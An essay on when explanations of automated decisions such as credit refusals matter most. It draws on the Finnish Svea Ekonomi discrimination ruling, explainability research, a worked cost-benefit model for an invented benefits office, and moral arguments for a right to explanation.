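# When and why explanations of automated decisions matter most

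## What counts as an explanation, who needs it and at what point

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a human makes relying on the software's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public agencies to award benefits, employers to shortlist applicants and hospitals to choose treatments. Most of the debate about explaining these decisions concerns whether an organisation owes people an explanation at all. A narrower question is at what point in the life of such a system an explanation does the most good.

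In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties in Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. He lived in a sparsely populated rural area, spoke Finnish as his first language, and had no payment defaults in the lender's own records or in the credit register. When he asked why he had been refused, the company first replied that its decision required no justification, according to *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which tracks automated decision-making in Europe. The company then said that a scoring service had rated him by statistical methods, using data from several databases.

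The man went to Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. His score was based on factors such as his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue. The system awarded points to each group according to its share of people with poor credit records, so men got fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The lender had never asked about his income. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found multiple discrimination, banned the practice and attached a conditional fine of €100,000. In a statement on the website of Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the Ombudsman described the ruling as the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit granting and said the lender's procedure was not exceptional.

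### Three questions about one refusal

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, defines an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker went from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. This is stricter than ordinary speech, where almost any clarifying information counts. An explanation in the stricter sense should let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the output. Neither of Svea Ekonomi's replies met this standard, because neither named any input.

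The group then lists three questions, and an explanation should be able to answer at least one of them. One is what the main factors in the decision were, ideally in order of weight. For the refused man, these were residence, sex, age and language. It matters as much that income, debts and employment played no part.

Another question is whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision. In this case, the applicant would have met the lender's criteria if he had been either a woman or a Swedish speaker, but a higher salary would have made no difference.

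The remaining question is why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes, or two different-looking cases had the same one. A woman of his age, with his address, language and clean record, would have got the credit. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) reports that the model also ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently when other variables were held constant. Conversely, on the factors known to have counted, a well-paid neighbour and an unemployed one would have scored the same if both were Finnish-speaking men of the same age with clean files.

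A counterfactual is an explanation of what would have had to differ for the decision to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. More generally, a system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had the values *v′* and everything else had stayed the same. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, though Wachter et al. accept that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to hear about, because some facts about a person are easier to alter than others.

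They want explanations to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. One explanation may not do all three. In the Finnish case, "You would have got the loan if you were a woman" gives the man excellent grounds for a complaint but doesn't help him with his next application. The £45,000 counterfactual gives the applicant a target, but little reason to think that anything went wrong.

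### Process explanations and case explanations

A case explanation gives the reasons for one person's outcome, such as this man's refusal. A process explanation describes how the system decides in general: its purpose, inputs, rules and known limits. Svea Ekonomi's might have read, "We score applicants without payment defaults by the credit records of people of the same sex, age, language and area, and we do not consider income."

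In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi similarly distinguish explanations of system functionality from explanations of specific decisions. They add that only functionality can be explained before a decision is made, because there are not yet any reasons for the outcome. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, separates "process-based" from "outcome-based" explanations. Process-based explanations cover more than system functionality because they also include evidence of good governance, such as who chose the training data and how they checked it for bias.

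An explanation of the general process is no substitute for an explanation of the individual case. A bank in Berlin rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, according to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine due to GDPR violation*, the bank sent general information about its scoring procedure and nothing about his own case, so he could not tell which data had counted against him. The Berlin data-protection authority fined the bank €300,000, as the city's website records in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. The bank should have given him the main reasons for the refusal. According to NCPDP's *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's regulator, these include the data it used, the factors in the decision and the criteria for rejection.

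A process explanation can still sometimes tell a person most of what they need to know about their own case. If the Finnish lender had published the sentence above, the man could have guessed at his own case explanation without help. This works for a points table with about four known factors, but it would not have worked for a model with hundreds of interacting inputs.

### Code, readable models and test results

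Publishing the code often passes for explanation. In a February 2025 ruling on automated credit decisions, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an explanation doesn't need to trace the flow of bits through a computer, just as understanding a person's reasons doesn't require tracing the signals through their neurons.

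A model simple enough to read directly is better, because explanations of its individual decisions take little work to produce and are easy to check. With a scorecard, anyone who has the table can add up the score by hand. But somebody still has to give the explanation to the person affected. The Finnish system appears to have been about as simple as such systems get, but this didn't help the applicant because nobody showed it to him.

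Accuracy testing also does not explain individual decisions. According to AlgorithmWatch, men do default more often than women, so a test of how well the scores predicted default across thousands of customers could well have supported the lender. It would not have shown whether this man was refused this loan because of his sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues write that evidence about overall performance cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision. They also grant that some errors and some discrimination show up only in aggregate and would not be revealed by explaining any single case.

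### How to get a case explanation out of an opaque model

Many models are too complex to read, but an investigator can still explain a single output by experiment. They change one input at a time in the applicant's record, run each altered record through the model and note which edits change the result. For the Finnish applicant, switching "male" to "female" turns the refusal into an approval, and so does switching "Finnish" to "Swedish". Technical papers call this a local explanation, because it holds for this applicant and people like him. Another applicant's refusal might depend on a missed payment.

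The next step is to check the stated reason. An explanation implies a rule, *e*, which must give the same answer as the model, *f*, for the applicant's data, *x*, so that *e(x) = f(x)*. The rule must also match the model for records *x′* that differ only slightly from his, so that *e(x′) = f(x′)*. Suppose the lender had told the man that it refused him because his credit history was too short. That reason also implies a refusal for a woman with the same short history, whose record is the closest to his. The model approves her, so the reason fails the second condition, even though most people would accept it.

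An explanation that passes such a check is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for the output, not just a plausible one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this property counterfactual faithfulness and note that an examiner can measure it as the proportion of cases in which the rule and the model agree. The check requires access to the model's answers but not its internals, so a company can undergo it without revealing trade secrets.

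But an examiner can vary only what the record contains. If the model had used shopping data instead of a box marked "sex", it could have inferred sex from the purchases, and no one could have tested for that without knowing which applicants were men. So the organisation has to collect information it is not supposed to act on, and keep it for testing only. It also has to store the inputs to each decision. A doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons a year later, though not always accurately, but an examiner cannot test a software decision whose inputs have been deleted.

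Asking a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain its own decision seems to offer a short cut. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations are faithful in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They gave seven models three prediction tasks, on incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each task had so few possible inputs that the researchers could record the model's prediction for every one and work out exactly how small a change would flip it. They then asked the models for counterfactuals.

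When the models weren't asked for the smallest change, they proposed changes that nearly always flipped the prediction but were far larger than needed. They found the smallest sufficient change in only 2.89% of cases on average. For house prices, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest possible house on every measure 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would flip the prediction, the models mostly proposed changes too small to flip it. On the income task, the share of proposed changes that flipped the prediction fell from about 97% to 36%.

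A loan applicant, for example, is told either that she would have been approved on ten times her salary, which is true but doesn't help her, or that another £500 would have been enough, which would help her if it were true. The models in the study are now old, but the more capable ones were not consistently better, so the problem may persist in newer models. The result supports an earlier recommendation by Doshi-Velez and colleagues to treat the explanation system as separate from the decision system and to test it separately.

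### Four audiences and five moments

People other than the refused man might also need to know how the score worked. The ICO guidance distinguishes affected people, staff who use the system's output and must explain what it means, and auditors or other outside reviewers. It helps to split the staff into two groups, which makes four audiences.

The affected person wants to know whether to complain, reapply or give up. The overseer, the person who can check, correct or overrule the output, needs to know what the system leaves out. In this case, "it has no information on income" would have been more useful than any list of weights. The European Data Protection Board's notice *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* reports that a second Finnish ombudsman classed the company's online credit service as automatic decision-making, so there may have been no overseer.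 The organisation's own staff choose the system, maintain it and answer the letters. AlgorithmWatch describes the scoring system as an outside provider's, while Sargeant and Magnusson describe it as the company's own. If it was bought in, the staff answering this applicant may not have known the reasons themselves. A regulator or court needs enough information to decide whether the reasons were lawful, which usually means information about both the single case and the pattern behind it.

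These audiences can learn something at five moments.

| Moment | What the organisation can explain | The Finnish loan |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The process, plus the outcomes of invented cases | Staff enter a man and a woman with otherwise identical records and see two different results |
| At launch | The process, to applicants, staff and overseers | A notice that the score uses sex, age, language and residence, and ignores income |
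| With each decision | The case, to the affected person and any overseer | The refusal arrives with its main factors |
| On challenge | The case in more depth, to the person, a regulator or a court | Two unhelpful replies, then an investigation of more than a year |
| After a change | The new process, and which outcomes differ from before | An account of whatever replaced the banned scoring method |

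The lender explained its decision only when challenged, and did so badly. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a financial company used an algorithm to reject creditworthy credit card applicants and did not sufficiently explain the reasons when they asked.

A real person's case can't be explained before it exists, but a pair of invented applicants would have exposed the role of sex before the system had refused anyone. The moments for explanation also depend on one another. If a lender doesn't arrange before launch to store each applicant's inputs, it may be unable to explain a decision when someone challenges it. A change can be an update, when someone deliberately alters the model, rules, data or threshold, or drift, when the cases change but the system does not. Drift is awkward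 because no one may notice that there is anything new to explain.

People want to know different things before a system launches than after it has refused them something. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people without technical training, recruited at a job agency and a housing complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Each had to decide whether to adopt one system, either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for geriatric care, and could ask any questions first. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. Twenty-four interviews are too few to measure how common this pattern is, but they suggest that a technical description at launch may miss what the most worried people want to know.

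Writers disagree about when explaining an automated decision is worth the effort. Some argue that explanation matters most when a process is new or has just changed, because errors are most likely then and nobody yet has grounds for confidence in it. Others argue that every consequential decision needs its own explanation, however old and reliable the system. A third group argues that testing and auditing protect people better than explanations do.

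They disagree on four questions of fact. The first is whether explanation prevents wrongful decisions, meaning decisions that are mistaken, unlawful or based on a factor that should not have counted. The second is whether explaining early produces a well-founded first estimate of how often a process goes wrong, and for whom. The third is whether explanations help overseers catch errors. The fourth is what happens to trust and oversight when the system changes.

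## The case for explaining most when a process is new or has changed

Explaining a decision takes time that someone could spend on other work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a doctor who explains every diagnosis and treatment plan to a colleague. She might make fewer mistakes, but she would also see fewer patients. This is why newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues and experienced doctors do not. An experienced doctor is less likely to err, so her explanations would prevent less harm, and they would take up more valuable time.

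People who want explanations focused on new and newly changed systems apply this reasoning to software. An organisation that can't explain everything indefinitely should put its effort where it prevents the most harm.

### When people owe each other reasons

Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe three conditions under which society expects a human decision-maker to give reasons. First, the decision must affect somebody else. An investor need not explain losing his own money, but he may well owe an explanation to a client whose money he loses. Second, knowing that the decision was wrong must have some value, usually because someone can then compensate the injured person or decide better next time. A casino gains nothing from hearing why a gambler placed a winning roulette bet, because it cannot recover the money and the situation will not recur.

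Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a lender refuses a loan without reading the credit report. The outcome may look wrong, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. Or the decision-maker may be able to profit at other people's expense. Company directors can, so society may want them to explain their decisions publicly and in advance even when nothing seems wrong.

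These factors are all matters of degree, and none is decisive. A demand for reasons may be justified on weak evidence of a mistake if the injury is serious and a court could easily put it right, or for a small harm if the evidence is strong.

Newness strengthens the case for explaining decisions because it gives people a reason to suspect errors. A refused loan does as much damage in a system's tenth year as in its first month, and a correction is worth as much. But in the first month, nobody has watched the system handle real applicants. The application form might record monthly income, for example, when the model was built to use annual income. Staff have good reason to expect mistakes of this kind before any single decision looks odd. After several thousand decisions and a proper check of some of them, staff have less reason to expect such mistakes, and it becomes fairer to ask an applicant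 what seems wrong with her own case.

An old system can still give grounds for suspicion. The Finnish applicant was refused despite a clean credit record, which was a good enough reason to ask for an explanation, however old the scoring method was.

### New policies and settled ones

Doshi-Velez and colleagues find a similar pattern in American administrative law, as it stood in 2017. An agency that adopted a new policy had to explain the change publicly. Once the policy was in place, a court reviewing a single decision usually assumed the decision was correct unless someone produced evidence against it. The agency had to show only that it had not decided arbitrarily or at random.

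The junior doctor gives case explanations to an overseer, whereas the agency gives a process explanation to the public. Under the strongest form of this view, an organisation should give both. It should publish a process explanation at launch and after every change, and attach a case explanation to every decision until it has a record to rely on. After that, it should explain individual decisions when someone challenges them.

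A junior doctor improves with practice, partly because a senior colleague corrects her, but a software points table that gives men fewer points than women in its first week will still do so in its tenth year unless somebody changes it. Such a system becomes safer over time only if people find and fix its faults, so a process should be called "settled" only if someone has checked it.

Much of the cost of explaining decisions also comes before launch, because an organisation has to arrange by then to store what the explanations will need. An organisation that can explain its first year of decisions has therefore already met that cost. If explaining later years costs almost nothing extra, it has little reason to stop.

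### Who makes the claim outright

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems meet a standard of explanation similar to the one people meet. They want to revisit the question periodically because there was little data on what explanations cost. They oppose requiring explanations for everything, because a company might never sell a smart toaster if the toaster had to explain why the bread is ready. They do not say that automated decisions need explaining most when the system is new. They would accept a slightly less accurate loan system if people could then verify that it did not discriminate, and they set no time limit on this.

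Their closing comparison of ways to hold AI accountable comes closer to the claim. In it, statistical evidence suits problems where people can wait for some harm to happen and then measure it, while explanation suits incompletely specified problems with unclear objectives and possibly faulty inputs. A process on its first day has produced no outcomes to measure, so on this reasoning explanation should have its greatest advantage then. They do not draw this inference themselves.

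Explicit statements of the claim are rare, but one of the closest comes from product design. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines, grouped by when they apply, and had 49 design practitioners test them on 20 popular products. At the start, designers should make clear what the system can do and how often it may make mistakes. When the system goes wrong, users should be able to find out why it did what it did. Over time, designers should update the system cautiously and tell users about changes.

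This roughly matches the view's proposed timetable, with process explanations at launch and after changes, and case explanations in between. But the products were things like music recommenders and navigation apps, and a benefit claimant can't skip a decision the way a listener can skip a song. The guidelines also make the explanation of a single output depend on whether something has gone wrong, not on how old the product is.

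The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists five things that affect the explanation people want: the sector, the impact on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. The list does not include whether the process is new. It came largely from research with the public, including two citizens' juries that the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) describes. Thirty-six people, chosen to reflect the population of England, heard evidence and debated for five days. For each of four scenarios, they chose between three systems: one that was 75% accurate with a full explanation, one that was 85% accurate with a partial explanation, and one that was 95% accurate with no explanation.

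For stroke diagnosis and kidney matching, most jurors chose the most accurate system and went without explanations. For shortlisting job candidates and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme, they tended to give up accuracy to get an explanation. No juror thought explanations were necessary in every context.

The juries are weak evidence against the importance of newness, because the organisers told the jurors how accurate each system was, which nobody can do for a new system. The medical results fit the view that newness matters, since jurors given a high accuracy figure mostly stopped asking for reasons. The recruitment and policing results fit it badly. Jurors in those cases had the same figures and still wanted explanations, partly so that people could challenge a rejection or see that there was no bias, so a good record would presumably not have changed their minds.

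### Well-studied problems and incomplete ones

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue more generally, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a system does not need explanations if bad results have no significant consequences. It also does not need them, they argue, if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in enough real applications, to trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. Their examples of systems that need no explanation are those that serve advertisements, sort postal codes and prevent aircraft collisions.

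Everywhere else, they argue, explanation is needed because someone has stated the problem incompletely. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is and allow for it, but nobody can calculate the effect of a consideration they left out.

They describe five situations in which this happens. Scientists cannot fully define the knowledge they are looking for. Engineers cannot list every way a complex system might fail. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to code every aspect of fairness, or may guard against the biases it knows about and miss another. A clinic may tune a system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will take the drugs. And two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict in ways that nobody fully understands until a case comes up. In each situation, an explanation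 is one way to reveal the gap.

A new system for consequential decisions qualifies for neither exemption, because its errors matter and it has no history in real applications. It may qualify for the second later, but it should lose that exemption after a substantial change until someone has validated the new version. This is a good argument for explaining most when a system is new or has changed, if people agree on what a correct decision is and can eventually find out whether the system made one. If they disagree about what counts as fair, more years of use will not settle what the system should do, and the argument supports explaining its decisions for as long as it runs.

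The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) accepts the two exemptions in general but objects that the examples ignore who receives the explanation. Passengers may not care how a collision-avoidance system works, but the aviation company has to keep it under control. Most people never think about postal sorting, but the engineers who debug the sorter do.

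The same objection applies to the word "new". According to *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), what users already know can affect whether they need an explanation. Overseers who work with a system every day build up this knowledge, and so does the organisation. An applicant may encounter the system only once in her life, so it is new to her. The organisation can tell her that it has checked the process and found few errors, which is useful, but she still can't tell whether her own decision is one of them.

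### When an explanation is worth its cost

An example makes the trade-off easier to see. The benefits office in it is invented, and so are all its figures. It uses software to decide applications for a £2,000 hardship grant, and it refuses 10,000 people a year. Sending a case explanation with a refusal costs £6 in staff time. The explanation is worth sending when

*p × d × r × H > c*

Here *p* is the chance that the refusal is wrongful, and *d* is the chance that an explanation exposes the mistake. *H* is the harm from a wrongful refusal, *r* is the share of that harm that a correction undoes, and *c* is the cost of explaining.

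Suppose three in ten wrongly refused applicants would spot the error if they saw the reasons, so *d* is 0.3. A successful appeal recovers 80% of the loss, because the money arrives late and some people fall behind on their rent before it comes, so *r* is 0.8. With *H* at £2,000, an explanation of a wrongful refusal is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × £2,000, or £480, on average. The office doesn't know which refusals are wrongful, so it has to multiply the £480 by *p*. Explanations break even when *p* is £6 ÷ £480, or 1.25%.

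| Process | Chance that a refusal is wrongful | Expected benefit of one explanation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5% | £24.00 | £6.00 |
| Break-even | 1.25% | £6.00 | £6.00 |
| Settled | 0.5% | £2.40 | £6.00 |

On these figures the office should explain every refusal while the process is new and stop doing so automatically once it has settled.

The conclusion depends on the other numbers. If a wrongful refusal cost the applicant £20,000, the break-even point would fall to 0.125%, and the office would have to keep explaining decisions even after the process had settled. It would also have to do so for a £2,000 grant if explanations cost less than £2.40 each. Cheap explanations therefore weaken the case for explaining most when a process is new or has changed, provided that they are good. If the office sent a vague paragraph that let only one in twenty wrongly refused applicants spot the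 mistake, the break-even point would rise to 7.5%, and explanations would cost more than they saved even on the first day.

Real organisations also have to consider cost. In the ICO's industry discussions, some participants said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the obstacle was more likely money and staff. Jurors also mentioned the savings. *Identifying Explanation Needs* points out that survey respondents tend to accept an offer that appears to be free, so surveys that only ask people whether they want an explanation don't account for cost.

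American constitutional law has a similar test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about the procedure owed to people before the government stops their benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts must consider the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone, the probable value of additional safeguards, and the burden of those safeguards on the government. These factors correspond roughly to *H*, *p*, the combination of *d* and *r*, and *c*, respectively. The Court did not multiply them, but *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* (Chandler, 2011) turned them into the parameters of an interactive demonstration.

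The formula understates the value of explaining early because it treats each refusal separately, although the same software fault can cause many. Suppose a fault in the invented office's system would cause 200 wrongful refusals, spread evenly over the year. If an applicant's explanation reveals the fault at the end of January and the office fixes it then, the fix prevents about 183 of them. A fix at the end of November prevents about 17. An explanation in the first month can therefore be worth far more than the £480 it brings one applicant.

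### How many clean cases are enough

On the first day nobody knows *p*, and the 5% in the table is only a cautious guess. The office needs a first well-founded estimate of how often the process goes wrong and for whom.

To check a new or changed process, a caseworker takes refusals at random, reads the explanation and the file for each, and decides whether the refusal was right. She needs the explanation because the result alone can mislead her. For example, the software may have refused an applicant because of his address when he was actually ineligible because of his income. That refusal was correct, but the software might then wrongly refuse an eligible person at the same address.

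If the true rate of wrongful refusals is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases all turn out clean is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The caseworker sets this chance equal to 0.05 and solves for *p*, which gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. If *p* were any higher, a clean run would have less than a one-in-twenty chance. Unless the sample is small, the bound is close to 3 ÷ *n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 5% after 60 clean cases and 1.25% after 240. The office's break-even point is 1.25%, so after 240 clean cases it can stop attaching an explanation to every refusal.

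A bad process fails this test quickly. If one refusal in twenty is wrongful, the caseworker has a 95% chance of finding at least one wrongful refusal in her first 59 cases. A good process can fail too, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only about a 30% chance of producing 240 clean cases in a row. One error in the sample raises the number of cases needed to about 380, and two errors raise it to a little above 500. An office that keeps extending the sample until it gets the result it wants has less than 95% confidence in that result, so it should choose the sample size beforehand.

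Someone has to check a random sample of cases, even if there are few complaints. The ICO warned that raising public awareness of AI could normalise its use and make people less likely to question it. Complaints could then fall while errors continued.

Checking also costs money. If each check costs £30, 240 checks cost £7,200. Once the process has settled at 0.5%, the office saves a net £3.60 for each explanation it no longer sends, after subtracting what the explanation was worth. It therefore recovers the cost of the checks after 2,000 refusals, or about ten weeks, not counting the benefit of any errors the checks correct. A charity that refuses 100 people a year would need 20 years to recover the same cost, so it would do better to explain every refusal and skip the calculation.

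### Restarting the count after an update

After an update, checking has to start again for the kinds of cases whose outcomes changed. Suppose the office changes how the software treats savings. It can run last year's applications, both the 10,000 it refused and those it approved, through the old and new versions and compare the results. Perhaps 300 outcomes differ. The new version treats the rest exactly as the old one did, so the earlier checks still count for them. For applications like the 300, the office has no track record for the new version, so it should go back to explaining each decision and checking a random sample. If about 300 such applications arrive each year, 240 checks will take nearly ten months.

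The comparison works only if the office kept the old inputs. It works better for a small rule change than for a model retrained from scratch, which may change outcomes in many kinds of cases for no obvious reason. It can also miss cases where the output stays the same but the right answer has changed, for instance because Parliament has widened eligibility for the grant. Those cases need a fresh count even though the software treats them as before.

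Overseers also need to know about the update, although telling them may not change what they do. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that changes in a model's explanations after an update did not affect people's tendency to follow its recommendations. With drift, there is no distinct change from which the office can restart the count, but a small random sample every month would at least give it a chance of noticing the drift.

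### Groups too small to show up in the sample

The main objection to this scheme is that a low average error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If people with no fixed address make up 2% of the refusals, a random sample of 240 will include about five of them. The rule of three is too rough for a sample of five, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 45% on the group's error rate, even if none of the five is wrong. The office can therefore have good evidence that the overall error rate is below 1.25% and almost no evidence about this group.

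The settled process in the table could be failing people without a fixed address badly. If it wrongly refused one in five of them and one in a thousand of everyone else, its overall error rate would be 0.5%. There would still be about a one-in-three chance that the five checked cases from the group contained no errors. An explanation would be worth 0.2 × £480, or £96, for each person in the group, and would cost £6. If the office stopped giving explanations because the average error rate was low, it would withdraw them from the people who gained most from them.

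Defenders of the view can reply that the office should sample cases and taper explanations separately for each group. It would check 240 cases from each group and stop explaining automatically to a group only when that group's own record allows it. With 200 refusals a year among people without a fixed address, checking 240 of their cases would take about 14 months. Most applicants would stop receiving automatic explanations within weeks of launch, while this group would continue to receive them into the second year.

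That is a sensible reply, but cost is a reason not to act on it for small groups. The extra 240 checks cost £7,200. If the group turned out to be as safe as everyone else, ending its explanations would save about £720 a year, so the office would need ten years to recover the money, and it would be cheaper to keep explaining. For a group that makes up 0.1% of refusals, collecting 240 cases would take 24 years, and somebody would have replaced the software by then. On this reasoning, tapering makes sense only for large groups, and small ones should get case explanations for as long as the system runs.

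The office also has to know which groups to check. It can sample people without a fixed address separately only if it records who lacks one and suspects that they might fare worse. The software might instead be failing people whose surnames contain an apostrophe, and nobody will sample them separately until one of them complains.

### Errors that the checker cannot recognise

A larger sample does not reveal mistakes that the checker fails to recognise. If the caseworker recognises only six in ten wrongful refusals, 240 clean cases put an upper bound of 1.25% on the rate of errors she can recognise, but the true error rate could be as high as about 2.1%. She would need 400 clean cases to bring the upper bound on the true rate down to break-even. This calculation assumes that she misses errors roughly at random. If she never recognises a certain kind of error, no number of clean cases can show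 how common it is.

Suppose Svea Ekonomi had checked 240 of its refusals before the Finnish complaint by comparing each score with the points table. Staff would probably have found that the software had added every score correctly. They could then have reported a 95% upper bound of 1.25% on the error rate, even though a tribunal later found the process discriminatory.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between uncertainty and incompleteness explains why. The rule of three measures uncertainty about how often a process breaks a standard the checker already has, but it cannot show that the standard is incomplete. To find that out, the office needs people with a different standard, such as a lawyer or an applicant, who can see how the process works. A discrimination lawyer who read a launch notice about the Finnish score could have objected to it immediately.

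## The case for explaining every consequential decision, and the law that requires it

The invented benefits office could stop explaining its refusals once it had good evidence that fewer than 1.25% of them were wrongful. A second group of writers would object even if every figure in that calculation were right. They think an applicant is owed reasons because of the decision's effect on her life and the power of the organisation that makes it, and neither shrinks as the software gets older.

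### Planning ahead and putting mistakes right

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model that scored teachers so the city could find the weakest and consider firing them. The model was complicated and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

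Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations. In her account, a right limits decision-makers' discretion. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that nothing else would protect that interest equally well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes.

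The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules. Before a decision, teachers who know how their city scores them can change how they teach or look for another job. If they are fired and know why, they can point out that the city used the wrong class's results. People also need to know the rules, and the reasons for them, to have any say in what the rules should be.

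The forward-looking and backward-looking parts depend on each other. People have little reason to spend three years on a qualification if a clerical error they cannot correct could then cause their application to be rejected.

Vredenburgh limits the right to explanation to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, either because the institutions can coerce them or because they provide things people need. Courts qualify, and so do many lenders and employers. The right doesn't apply when little is at stake. It also covers decisions made without software, because a bureaucracy can be just as opaque. Her other main example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the court never tells Josef K. what he is charged with.

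Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people need only evidence that something went wrong, which is easier to supply than an explanation. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer used a personality test and rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator.

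The evidence was enough for Behm, whose father is a lawyer, but Vredenburgh thinks most other applicants would have done nothing with it. Similarly, a woman may learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score without knowing that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To contest the rejection, she needs to know the rule and the employer's main reasons for having it.

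### A fair and accurate system that nobody can plan around

As a system improves, fewer people have mistakes to put right. This weakens the backward-looking part of this argument but not the forward-looking part, which is central to Vaassen's case in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022). He imagines a reliable, unbiased algorithm that people trust and whose decisions they can have checked by a second algorithm or a human. He argues that it could still undermine their autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives through their own plans and choices.

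His argument starts from a definition of explanation, on which one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving the other causes alone, changes the second or its probability. For example, weak references explain a failed job application if better references would have improved the applicant's chances. A system is opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp such explanations. Almost by definition, then, a person facing an opaque system doesn't know how to affect its decisions. She won't learn how from a more accurate system, or from an appeal that simply runs her case again.

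This also changes when an explanation is useful. Vaassen points out that people can explain a decision before anyone has made it: "If you applied this year, you would not get the job, because you haven't finished your degree." A student choosing between courses needs to know that years before the employer's software assesses her application, because even good reasons in a rejection letter would come too late to help her choose.

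The benefits office's formula leaves all this out, because it counts only the benefit to people who were wrongly refused. Let *a* be the value of an explanation to someone the office refused correctly. It might tell her, for instance, that she will qualify once her savings fall below a certain limit. An explanation is then worth sending when

*p × d × r × H + (1 − p) × a > c*

For the settled process, the first term was £2.40 and the cost was £6. Explaining is therefore worthwhile if *a* is more than about £3.62, which is small compared with a £2,000 grant. As errors become rarer, the first term falls, but the second rises slightly because more of the refusals are correct.

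Vaassen would probably not want to put a monetary value on autonomy, but the calculation shows that even a small value would be enough to justify the letters. That doesn't mean the office must write to everyone. If the savings limit is a fixed rule, the office could publish it once and give most applicants the same benefit at almost no cost. Individual letters are worth the money when the rule is too complicated for people to apply to themselves.

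In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) reports Chan's (2023) related argument that respecting patients' dignity and autonomy requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment to them. This is harder to accept than the argument about jobs and loans, because a patient can't get a better diagnosis by studying, and she may care more about getting well than about knowing how the software reached its answer. But she still has to make choices about her treatment, and she can't weigh a recommendation against her own priorities if all she knows is that the software is usually right.

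Personal autonomy can be a reason for caution about opaque systems without ruling them out. *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems* accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but allows that an organisation may sometimes be justified in using a system it can't explain.

### Why power needs public reasons

Vredenburgh and Vaassen are mainly concerned with the person who receives the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, thinks organisations owe explanations first to the whole political community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Software concentrates this power in fewer hands. No single person used to be able to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through a legislature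 or the courts. The chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, could bypass both by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

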